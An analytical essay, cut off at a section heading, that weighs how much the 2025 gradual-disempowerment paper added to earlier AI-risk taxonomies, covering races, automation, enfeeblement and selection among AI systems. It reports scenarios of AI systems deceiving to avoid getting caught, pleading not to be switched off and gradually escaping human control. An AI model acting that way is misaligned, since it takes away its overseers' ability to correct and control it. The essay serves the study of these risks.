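# What the 2025 accounts of gradual disempowerment added to the 2023–2024 categories of AI risk

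## The writings compared and how to judge what is new

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its future without any moment of takeover, as AI systems gradually replace people in the work, thinking and decisions on which economies, cultures and governments run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the hypothesis under that name. Researchers who catalogued the dangers of AI in 2023 and 2024 had already warned that competition would push firms and states to hand over control, that machines might take over most work, and that people who rely on machines for everything could forget how to manage without them. How much the 2025 paper added depends on what these earlier writers had argued and how strictly one defines "new".

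### The 2023 overview

The main earlier text is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. It came out in June 2023 and was revised that October. Because it is written for a wide audience, it mixes argument with invented stories, lists of remedies and sketches of how things might go well. It covers many kinds of large-scale disaster, including existential ones, meaning those from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

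*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is intentional harm, such as using AI to design a pathogen for an attack. The cause of an AI race is structural, because competition drives firms and states to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, although this serves nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents, such as a leak from a careless laboratory. With rogue AIs, the cause is internal to the system, which its developers cannot control. Hendrycks uses the same four categories in his later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

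Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause, so they put the automated economy, which they treat as a product of a race, in the race chapter. That chapter covers the military arms race, then the corporate race, then the idea that competition among AI systems works like natural selection. The part on the corporate race has two subsections, one on companies that cut corners on safety and one headed "Automated Economy". The second gives a paragraph each to four hazards: pressure to replace workers, mass unemployment, AI that automates AI research, and enfeeblement. The enfeeblement paragraph cites Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

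*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) nests racing, the automated economy and enfeeblement, so it is only partly true that the 2023 overviews listed them as separate dangers. The word "disempowerment" also appears in its conclusion, as the bottom of a slope down which a race leads, and in its chapter on rogue AIs, as something power-seeking systems might bring about. Searching for the word is therefore not enough to establish what was new in 2025.

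### The 2025 claim

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present, largely because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through human minds. AI that fills these roles better or more cheaply removes the need for people, and those who refuse to use it are at a competitive disadvantage. These systems then have less incentive to deliver what people want, and people have less leverage to insist on it. Losing influence in one system also makes it harder to keep influence in the others. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, and they think it could happen even if no AI system ever set out to seize power.

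The six authors, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, work at institutions that include Charles University in Prague, the Montreal AI institute Mila and the University of Toronto. A conference version followed in July 2025, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, with a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The abstract barely changed. "Human interests" became "human preferences" in one place, and a sentence about AI pursuing bad incentives more aggressively became one about AI amplifying existing misalignments. "Position" marks a genre in which authors defend a view. The paper supports its reasoning with historical cases and some economic statistics and reports no experiments, so testing it mostly means testing the reasoning.

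Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with two others that they say dominate current discussion: deliberate misuse, and a sudden grab for power by an AI system with aims of its own. That may fairly describe where most research effort went. But those two scenarios match only the malicious use and rogue AI categories of the 2023 overview. The contrast leaves out the other half of its categories, including the AI race, and the chapter on that race most resembles their own argument. Their reference list omits the overview, though it includes an earlier paper by Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, on which the overview's passage about evolution draws heavily.

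### Separate headings in the taxonomies

The 2024 taxonomies fit the picture of separate dangers better. The largest, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), sorts risks listed by other authors into a common scheme. The first version held more than 700 risks. By December 2024 the scheme had seven domains and 23 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The current version, published in *Patterns* in March 2026, holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

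| Notion | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Slattery and colleagues, 2026 version | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI race | A full chapter | Competitive dynamics (6.4) | One of the reasons why firms and states adopt AI |
| Automated economy | A subsection of the race chapter | Inequality and employment quality (6.2); devaluation of human effort (6.3) | A full chapter, "Misaligned Economy" |
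| Enfeeblement | A paragraph in that subsection | Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) | No heading; a remark on falling investment in human skills |
| Disempowerment | A word in two chapters | "Feeling disempowered", under 5.2 | The subject of the paper |

More than a year after the paper appeared, none of the 24 subdomains is dedicated to gradual disempowerment. The closest, 5.2, groups people who feel disempowered with people who become "cognitively enfeebled", as if these were related symptoms.

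The headings are weak evidence of what people believed about these risks, because they show only how people classified them. Slattery and colleagues note that their domains overlap and list as a limitation that they could not capture interactions between risks, so their catalogue cannot show whether anyone had noticed one. They also excluded commentaries, book chapters and any work devoted to a single category of risk, which are many of the places where someone might have argued that these dangers belong together. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so many frameworks will have omitted at least one of these dangers.

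### Terms

The term "alignment" causes the most confusion. In most writing on AI safety, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They apply it to AI systems and to societal systems, meaning large structures such as the economy, a culture or a state, which people influence and which shape people's lives in return. They do not claim that these systems satisfy everyone or are just.

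"Misaligned" can describe an AI system or an economy, and either can be misaligned without the other. Suppose every company runs on AI that does exactly what the owners ask, and the owners ask for lower costs and laws that favor them. None of the AI is misaligned, but the economy might still stop producing what most people want. Conversely, a chatbot that deceives its users is misaligned even if the economy around it continues to feed and house people.

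Defining alignment by what people want is problematic because culture shapes what they want. A culture that taught people to expect very little could count as fairly well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that one can still analyse how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it judges culture by welfare instead of by what people want, which is a different standard.

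*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways in which a societal system stays aligned with human interests. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, by voting, boycotts or strikes. Implicit alignment arises because the system needs human labour, thought or cooperation. A state that lives off taxes, for example, has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy, whether or not its rulers care about them. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Someone who buys fair-trade coffee on principle steers explicitly, while someone who just wants coffee adds to implicit alignment, though their purchases look the same. A strike is deliberate, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Some explicit steering therefore depends on the same need for people as implicit alignment does, and would fail if that need disappeared.

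Enfeeblement is the loss of skill, knowledge and capacity for self-government through reliance on AI. Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, regardless of the skills people keep. A surgeon who keeps her skills but loses all say in patients' treatment when her hospital switches to machines is disempowered but not enfeebled. A landlord who owns half the town but cannot draft a letter or read a contract without an AI assistant is enfeebled but still powerful. Each condition can lead to the other, so they are easy to confuse.

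Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute. People who are relatively disempowered may live well, even better than before, while their share of influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowered people as unable to command resources in any meaningful way, which does not quite fit their description of relative disempowerment in the economy, where people keep considerable wealth. The relative version makes more sense as a stage on the way to disempowerment, or as a matter of degree, than as an instance of that definition.

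An AI race is competition between firms or states that pushes each to build or deploy AI faster, or give it more control, than they would if they decided together. In an automated economy, AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions, so a country where human managers run robot factories would only partly qualify. Mutual reinforcement is the claim that losing human influence in one societal system causes further loss in the others. This is a stronger claim than that influence declines in all of them at once, which could have a common cause. The burden shifts when people use one system to correct another and then depend more on the correcting system to protect their interests, as when a state supports citizens who no longer earn wages.

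### A test of novelty

A text can treat an element of the argument in four ways. The element is absent if neither the word nor the idea appears. It is mentioned if the author names or predicts it but doesn't explain how it would happen. The entry by Slattery and colleagues mentions enfeebled people in this way. An element is argued with a mechanism if the author gives the steps and a reason for each, so that a critic could point to the step that fails. The 2023 overview does this for enfeeblement: people delegate out of convenience, have less reason to learn, and end up without the know-how to take the work back. An element is central if the main conclusion would fail without it. Institutions' dependence on people is central in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because most of the paper's argument relies on the premise that institutions serve people largely because they need them.

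The fictional stories in the overview are hard to grade. One of them, "Autonomous Economy", describes a series of steps from drafting emails to a world beyond human influence. It seems fair to count a step as argued if the story gives a reason for it, and as only mentioned if it doesn't. Length is a poor guide because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately simplified for general readers.

An element missing from the overview may still have appeared elsewhere in the field. When the repository was first released, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported that even the most thorough single framework missed about 30 percent of the risks found across all the frameworks. Kulveit and colleagues also name forerunners themselves. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow-rolling catastrophe in 2019. A 2023 taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell included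 a scenario in which competing institutions gradually hand control to AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues write that it matches theirs. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed that many smaller AI harms could accumulate until some trigger causes a collapse. Each element therefore has to be judged twice, once against the overview and once against the rest of the literature from before January 2025. If the second comparison finds no forerunner, the element is only provisionally new, because one may still turn up.

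A new argument can also be made from old parts. Kulveit and colleagues claim roughly this when they describe their paper as generalizing earlier work on how AI affects these systems in isolation. Such a combination deserves credit if the parts together support a conclusion that they do not support separately. For example, separate studies of wages, culture and government might show three declines. It is a further claim that the government cannot rescue wage earners because the same process is weakening their influence over the government. That claim could be new and still be false, and it needs evidence that none of the three studies supplies on its own.

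## Racing as a reason people give up control

Competition is the part of the 2025 argument with the most obvious precedent, because the 2023 overview devotes a chapter to it. Competition explains why people would hand control to machines even if they could see the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI race as a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and the group ends up worse off. They compare it to climate change, where companies and individuals put their own profit or convenience ahead of the harm from their emissions.

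The argument depends on four premises. More than one party can build or use powerful AI. Each expects to gain by moving faster or ceding more control, or to lose badly if only its rivals do so. Much of the danger falls on other people. Everyone would prefer that all parties held back, but nobody can make the others do so or check that they have. Without rivals, a developer would have no reason to race. If the danger fell only on the developer, ordinary prudence might be enough to restrain it. If the parties could enforce an agreement, they would have good reason to sign one. Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to coordinate and stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

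### Ten percent against 99 percent

In the main numerical example from Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while holding back means a 99 percent chance of defeat. The researchers say that rational leaders may then accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction, because people at war often think their survival is at stake anyway.

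This calculation covers only one side, and its 99 percent figure only makes sense if the enemy goes ahead. The enemy can do the same calculation, so the table below includes both sides. It assumes that war is coming, that each side that automates runs its own 10 percent risk, and that the two sides are equally likely to win if they make the same choice.

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
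| **A holds back** | No added risk of catastrophe; even odds in the war | 10% risk of catastrophe; otherwise A has a 99% chance of defeat |
| **A automates** | 10% risk of catastrophe; otherwise B has a 99% chance of defeat | 19% risk of catastrophe; otherwise even odds |

If both countries automate and each has a 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Neither country is more likely to win than if both had held back. If five countries automated, the risk would be about 41 percent.

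The 19 percent figure assumes the two risks are independent. If both sides used systems with the same hidden flaw, the systems would tend to fail together, and the risk of at least one failure could be as low as 10 percent. If a false alarm on one side could set off automated retaliation on the other, each side's risk would be higher than 10 percent.

Whether automating is rational depends on how much worse a leader thinks a catastrophe would be than defeat. On the table's assumptions, whatever the enemy does, leaders do better by automating if they think catastrophe is less than about 4.9 times as bad as defeat, and by holding back if they think it is more than about 5.4 times as bad. Between those figures, each side does best by copying the other. Leaders who care mostly about their own country could easily fall below the lower figure, since they might see little difference between national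 destruction and human extinction. A leader who cared equally about everyone, or about future generations, would probably be far above the higher one. So the trap applies to leaders with fairly narrow concerns, and the overview's argument depends on the premise that war makes people think that way.

### Racing between companies

Companies that fall behind lose customers and investors, which is less frightening than losing a war but much more common. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announcing in February 2023 that a race was starting. Within weeks, the company's new chatbot had threatened users. The researchers also attribute industrial disasters to competitive pressure. Ford designed the Pinto in only 25 months and put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, rushing to match Airbus, tested new flight software inadequately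 and trained pilots poorly, and 346 people died in two crashes. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, and a gas leak there in 1984 killed thousands.

These cases show that companies sometimes cut corners on safety, with disastrous results. They are weaker evidence that competition generally has this effect, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked them because they went wrong. Bhopal is also an odd example of a race, since the owners were saving money on an old plant, not rushing to launch a product. Cutting corners also isn't the same as giving up control. Boeing's case comes closest, because its software could move the aircraft's controls without the pilots' input.

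*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) explains how racing could lead companies to give up control. A company first gives AI narrow tasks and checks the results. After months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Instructions also become vaguer. A manager who used to write a detailed brief for each advertisement now asks for a campaign like the last successful one. To carry out such open-ended requests, the AI may need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and eventually the power to hire and fire. Convenience could explain several of these steps without any race. Competition matters most when a company wants to restore human approval, because doing so would make it slower and more expensive than its rivals.

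Hendrycks and colleagues argue that good intentions offer little protection against competitive pressure. They point out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a profit-making structure when it needed capital to keep up. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which then concluded that it had to commercialize too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that such employees' values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

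### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks means "evolutionary" fairly literally. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions under which natural selection occurs, none of which requires DNA: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks concludes that AI development meets all three. Developers build many AI systems with different abilities and goals. They base new systems on old ones, reusing code, data and designs, and they imitate competitors. Customers adopt some systems much more widely than others.

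Small advantages can then have large effects. If 1 percent of AI systems had a trait that led them to leave 10 percent more copies per generation than the rest, half of all systems would have it after about 48 generations. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that AI generations could be very short.

He expects selfish traits to spread. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that a power grid depends on is also harder to switch off than one nobody relies on, and people may protect an AI that pleads not to be turned off.

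Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that an AI counts as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a person. On that definition, selfish AI will spread if labour-saving AI does. But it doesn't follow that AI systems will deceive people or seek power, which are the frightening possibilities. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation.

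The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the main published objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. They accuse Hendrycks of establishing selection only in the minimal sense, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, the kind that tends to produce selfishness. AI systems are domesticated because developers decide which ones to build, change and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since some people breed dogs to fight.

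Boudry and Friederich also argue that fierce competition need not make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became safer too. Passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and an airline that neglected it could go bankrupt. They concede that AI is a harder case because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works inside. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) extends the argument to rival nations, which want powerful AI but gain nothing from AI that turns against its makers.

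Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding, and replies that developers have less choice than they seem to, because those who give up performance to select for unselfishness will lose to those who don't. He sees little point in distinguishing people's choices from natural selection if they choose whatever keeps them competitive. And once people depend on an AI system, it may be too late to breed out its bad traits.

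This reply works only where good behaviour reduces performance. Customers don't want AI that deceives them, so Boudry and Friederich seem to have the better argument about deception aimed at customers, unless developers keep failing to notice the deception. Hendrycks has a stronger case where the harm falls on strangers. Airline customers have a strong reason to pay for safety because a crash could kill them. People who buy AI may care much less about a danger they share with the whole world.

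The objection also doesn't affect most of the race argument. An obedient AI can still take decisions away from people, because buyers often pay for it to do so. Boudry and Friederich undermine a prediction about the character of future AI systems, and whether people could lose influence without that kind of AI is a separate question.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could become dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced without human supervision. They argue that this hasn't happened because GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 on its own. That example is now somewhat dated. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's AI model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. The article also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI cannot yet build its successor without human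 involvement but may be able to in the near future. People still decide which models to train and release, so Claude remains domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. They would add that an AI that designed its own successors would be planning, so the selection wouldn't be blind. That may be right, but planning by an AI would give people no more control than blind selection does.

### Competition in the 2025 paper

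In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues list competition first among firms' incentives to adopt AI. They add that firms can copy AI far more easily than they can train people, that governments regulate AI less than human labour, and that people invest less in skills they expect AI to replace. A company that insists on strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage against one that cedes control. They argue that the same pressure applies to government, cultural production and even social life, and predict that those who resist it will eventually lose their place to those who don't.

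The 2025 paper uses the same basic mechanism as the 2023 work but applies it more widely. Hendrycks had already written that companies and countries that resisted delegating to AI would lose out, while those that delegated would gain influence. The extension to culture also had a precedent in the overview, which describes how social media platforms with the most addictive content attract the most attention, so platforms that refuse to use it lose influence or fail.

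The emphasis does change, though, from which AI systems will spread, which the evolutionary passages of 2023 are mostly about, to which institutions will. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, human involvement is a disadvantage that competition removes. This argument doesn't depend on AI becoming selfish, so the comparison with dog breeding does little to weaken it. However, the overview had already made the same point about companies that keep using human labour.

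Applying the mechanism more widely also requires more argument than the paper gives. Competition removes human involvement only if those who keep it shrink, disappear or give in. This is plausible for companies, which go bankrupt. A country that keeps human officials might become poorer and less influential, but badly run states can survive for decades. A newspaper with human writers may lose readers to a cheaper one. Someone who prefers human friends is not competing with a neighbour who prefers a chatbot, although the neighbour may have less time for her. The pressure seems to weaken as one moves from markets to private life, which makes it harder to believe that people who resist will be displaced.

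Competition gives people a reason to hand over control, but it does not explain why institutions would then stop serving them, which Kulveit and colleagues also try to explain. Even a monopoly might neglect people once it no longer needed them.

### Can competitors hold back?

In 2026, people inside the industry described their situation in much the same terms as the 2023 overview. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement with 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, says that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They probably know the literature on AI races, so their statement isn't independent confirmation of the theory, but they are well placed to know whether the pressure is real.

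Developers then showed some restraint, or at least talked about it. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers seemed to have paused at about the same time without a formal agreement. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios article that appeared in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

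On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve the next model's security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The overview's verdict that safety concerns stand no chance against competition was too strong, since Anthropic accepted a delay in such a close race.

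It is less clear how much too strong the claim is. The evidence of restraint is Anthropic's own account of a short delay, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic was still releasing models in November. Part of the delay may also serve the company's own interests, since better security makes its models harder to steal. At least one competitor does not appear to have slowed down: Freedom Bunker counts four new models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

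The developers don't seem to think voluntary restraint is enough. Anthropic is trying a rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and he argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI also suggested a common measure of progress, based on how well models predict text during pretraining. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

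Companies caught in a collective action problem would want rules that bind everyone and a way to check compliance, but so might large companies that wanted to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. The training delay is better evidence of a willingness to hold back than calls for regulation, because it burdens Anthropic and imposes nothing on smaller firms.

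Even a binding American law would not end the race between countries. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His reasoning resembles that of the leader in the war example, who accepts one danger because losing looks worse. However, Amodei also thinks that developers can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

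All these proposals concern a small number of developers, who can at least talk to one another and whom regulators can watch. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe also involves every bank, ministry and broadcaster that uses AI. A speed limit on new models would give these organizations more time to adapt. But a bank could still replace human approval of loans with the models it already has, and its rivals would have a reason to do the same.

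## The automated economy and enfeeblement in 2023

In the "Automated Economy" subsection of their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues cover both job losses and the loss of human expertise as AI replaces workers. If a bank replaces its loan officers with AI and its rivals follow, the officers have to find other work, and after some years there may be nobody at the bank who knows how to judge a loan. In about a page, the discussion moves from companies replacing workers to a population that no longer understands how its own civilization works.

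### From lost jobs to lost skills

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies face competitive pressure to replace workers with AI, much like the pressure that clothing companies with manual looms faced from industrial ones. The displaced workers might not find other jobs, they argue, because earlier machines were tools that made people more productive, while a human-level AI agent could by definition do anything a person could. It could also work around the clock, think faster and run many copies at once. This reasoning depends on AI reaching human level at all tasks, and they don't claim to know when that will happen.

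Mass unemployment could then greatly increase inequality and leave people dependent on whoever owns the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give this a single sentence and don't discuss what the owners might do with their power, or whether a government could tax them. They also warn that AI could take over AI research. Ten thousand copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, might make decades of progress in a few months, and people would no longer be driving the development of AI.

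Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people could become enfeebled even if society supports everyone who has lost a job. People may hand over more and more tasks to AI because it is convenient. As life becomes faster and more complicated, partly because of AI, relying on it even more may be the only workable response. In this scenario, AI eventually does nearly all intellectual work and then physical work too. People have little reason to study or practise, so they lose their know-how and come to depend on AI completely. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that humanity would then no longer be flourishing or in effective control.

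The passage therefore describes two kinds of dependence. An unemployed engineer who lives on an allowance from an AI company depends on the company's owners, although she may be as competent as ever. Someone who can't cook, budget or read a map without AI depends on the machines, whoever owns them. The 2023 argument is mostly about dependence on machines. It covers dependence on owners, which is closer to the concerns of the 2025 paper, only briefly and with little explanation of the mechanism.

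People might also be able to regain lost know-how if the AI cooperated, since an AI that can run a power grid could presumably teach people to run one. But the dependence would be hard to reverse. Training enough engineers would take years, the AI would have to keep running the grid in the meantime, and people would need to want the training.

Hendrycks and colleagues end their chapter on racing with six proposals, including safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions, and public control of general-purpose AI, which might reduce dependence on private owners. None of the six is about keeping people skilled, even though human oversight only works if the overseers understand the decisions they review.

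### Where "enfeeblement" came from

The worry is much older than the taxonomies of AI risk. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, traces it to E. M. Forster's 1909 science-fiction story "The Machine Stops". Its characters live inside a machine that meets all their needs, and they understand less and less of how it works. Engineering turns into ritual, and the Machine slowly breaks down because nobody can repair it. Russell's index lists the problem as "enfeeblement of humans".

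Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimates that the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching. Books could store knowledge, but only people could use it, so civilization continued only because each generation learned how to run it. Machines can now both store knowledge and act on it. Russell thinks that once people have no practical reason to pass their civilization on, the resulting loss of knowledge will be very hard to reverse.

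He calls this a tragedy of the commons. Years of study may seem pointless to any one person if machines already have the skills, but if everyone thinks that way, humanity loses its autonomy. Like the AI race, this is a collective action problem, but it can arise without rival firms or states, because even a single, well-meaning AI monopoly would create the same temptation to stop learning.

Russell also doesn't expect better AI design to solve the problem. A well-designed machine might insist that people stay in charge, much as a parent stops tying a child's shoelaces, but he fears that "myopic, lazy humans" would disagree. He therefore proposes a cultural movement to make people value autonomy and ability, and compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta.

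A premise of the argument is that people learn mainly because they have to. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell defends this by saying that children who grow up in the wild may learn to survive but show no interest in physics or poetry. He thinks scientific curiosity is a product of culture, and that societies reward learning with grades and Nobel Prizes mostly because it is useful. If learning stopped being useful, this system might decay quickly.

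Russell's argument seems too pessimistic about some skills. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. But a society also needs people who understand sewage treatment and bankruptcy law, and few would study those for fun. The argument is strongest for this dull but necessary knowledge, which people would also need if they wanted to take back control.

Russell quotes a line from Forster that is closer to the 2025 argument than to the 2023 one. The main character, Kuno, complains of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". The people in the story are weak and ignorant, but the Machine keeps them alive because it still depends on them. Russell discusses what Forster wrote about lost skills but not this remark.

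*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the term "enfeeblement" to the taxonomies, listing it as one of eight speculative hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika define it as people delegating so many important functions to machines that know-how erodes, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends completely on machines. They cite nobody for this, but compare it to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after helpless people aboard a spaceship. Russell's book and the 2023 overview make the same comparison.

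In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika describe people losing their economic role first and their skills afterwards, whereas in the 2023 overview the loss of skills completes people's dependence. In the 2022 version, AI becomes faster and cheaper than human labour, and organizations cede control to it to keep up. People may then become "economically irrelevant" and may find it hard to get back into industries that AI has automated, after which they lose the incentive to learn. This account is only a few sentences long, but it already contains the idea that people could lose control of the future because the economy stops needing them. It does not explain why being needed gave them control in the first place.

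Hendrycks and Mazeika also adapt a standard risk formula that helps explain why enfeeblement is dangerous, although they don't apply it to enfeeblement. In the formula, risk grows with the severity of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, and shrinks with their ability to cope. Enfeeblement reduces that ability, so a city that can't run its hospitals without AI will suffer more from a cyberattack, a software fault or a dispute with its AI supplier, even if enfeeblement hasn't made any of these more likely.

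### The "Autonomous Economy" story

After the argument about natural selection, Hendrycks and colleagues tell the same history as a story. Some of its steps repeat arguments made elsewhere in the chapter, and others go beyond them.

| Step in the story | Reason given in the story | Argued outside the story? |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate simple tasks and supervise less | AI does them faster and better | Yes |
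| Companies automate whole departments | AI costs less, and rivals use it | Yes |
| People cede more control because business moves too fast to follow | AI systems deal with one another at machine speed | Partly, as a loop driven by speed and complexity |
| People lose the capacity to govern themselves | They have little reason to learn | Yes |
| People lose social skills and the ability to cooperate | AI companions require no compromise | No |
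| Turning off some AI systems is no longer an option | Some people want AI to have rights | Yes, briefly |
| AI systems pursue their own goals, with catastrophic results | Natural selection favours selfish traits | Yes, at length |

The speed loop is the most important of these steps for the comparison with the 2025 accounts. AI systems make decisions quickly, which speeds up business. People then fall behind, so companies give AI more decisions. This can happen without anyone losing skill, since even a brilliant trader couldn't be trained to review a thousand deals a second. Because the loop can push skilled people out of decisions, it is a mechanism for disempowerment more than for enfeeblement. It is strongest where speed is an advantage, as in trading or cyberdefence. A court or a planning committee can take its time, unless the people waiting for its decision can go elsewhere.

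The loss of cooperation appears only in the story. AI companions offer pleasant company without needing anything in return, so people spend less time with one another and get worse at working together. A population that cannot cooperate would struggle to organize a strike or a political party, so this loss could connect private life with political power. Hendrycks and colleagues don't make that connection. Before moving on to AI rights, they say that people become too dependent on AI to reverse the process.

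The step about rights is rather weak, because the story relies only on "some people" believing in AI rights. Many people believe that animals have rights, yet farmers slaughter animals by the billion. Still, people may well protect AI systems they have grown attached to, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue elsewhere in the chapter.

The story's last step, in which selfish AI systems ignore human wellbeing, depends on the disputed claim that selection will produce such systems. The argument about enfeeblement doesn't depend on that claim. In their discussion of how risks connect, Hendrycks and colleagues write that rapid automation could lead to "eroded human control and enfeeblement, an existential risk". On that view, humanity could have suffered an existential catastrophe by the middle of the story, before any AI had turned against anyone.

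### Skills without power, and power without skills

People can be disempowered without being enfeebled. A country's schools might still produce good engineers, nurses and farmers while its companies, ministries and army run on AI. A strike by the engineers would then have no effect. If they had land, fuel and machinery, they could set up a smaller economy of their own, where their skills would be worth a great deal. But if the owners of the AI also held the land and fuel, the engineers would have nothing to bargain with.

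In a second country, hardly anyone can do anything without AI, but every adult has a vote and an equal share in the companies that own it. These people are enfeebled, but they could still live much as they choose, like an heir with an honest trustee. If the AI advises them to sell their shares or change the constitution, however, they can't tell whether the advice is good. Their votes and property give them real power only as long as the AI is faithful to them or somebody can detect when it isn't.

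Hendrycks and Mazeika link economic irrelevance to enfeeblement because people whose work isn't needed also have less reason to train. People who can't check what AI does may then give up their influence without realizing it. Neither outcome is inevitable. A country that no longer needs its people's work could keep its schools going out of pride. A country where most people can't check AI might need only a few thousand independent experts to audit it, since most voters today couldn't check the design of a nuclear reactor either. Control probably depends on whether enough people can still check the machines and whether the rest have reason to trust them, while average skill may matter much less.

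So a finding that AI makes people less skilled would support the 2023 argument about enfeeblement, but it wouldn't show that people were losing power. Evidence that everyone was keeping their skills wouldn't refute the 2025 argument either.

### Evidence that people lose skills

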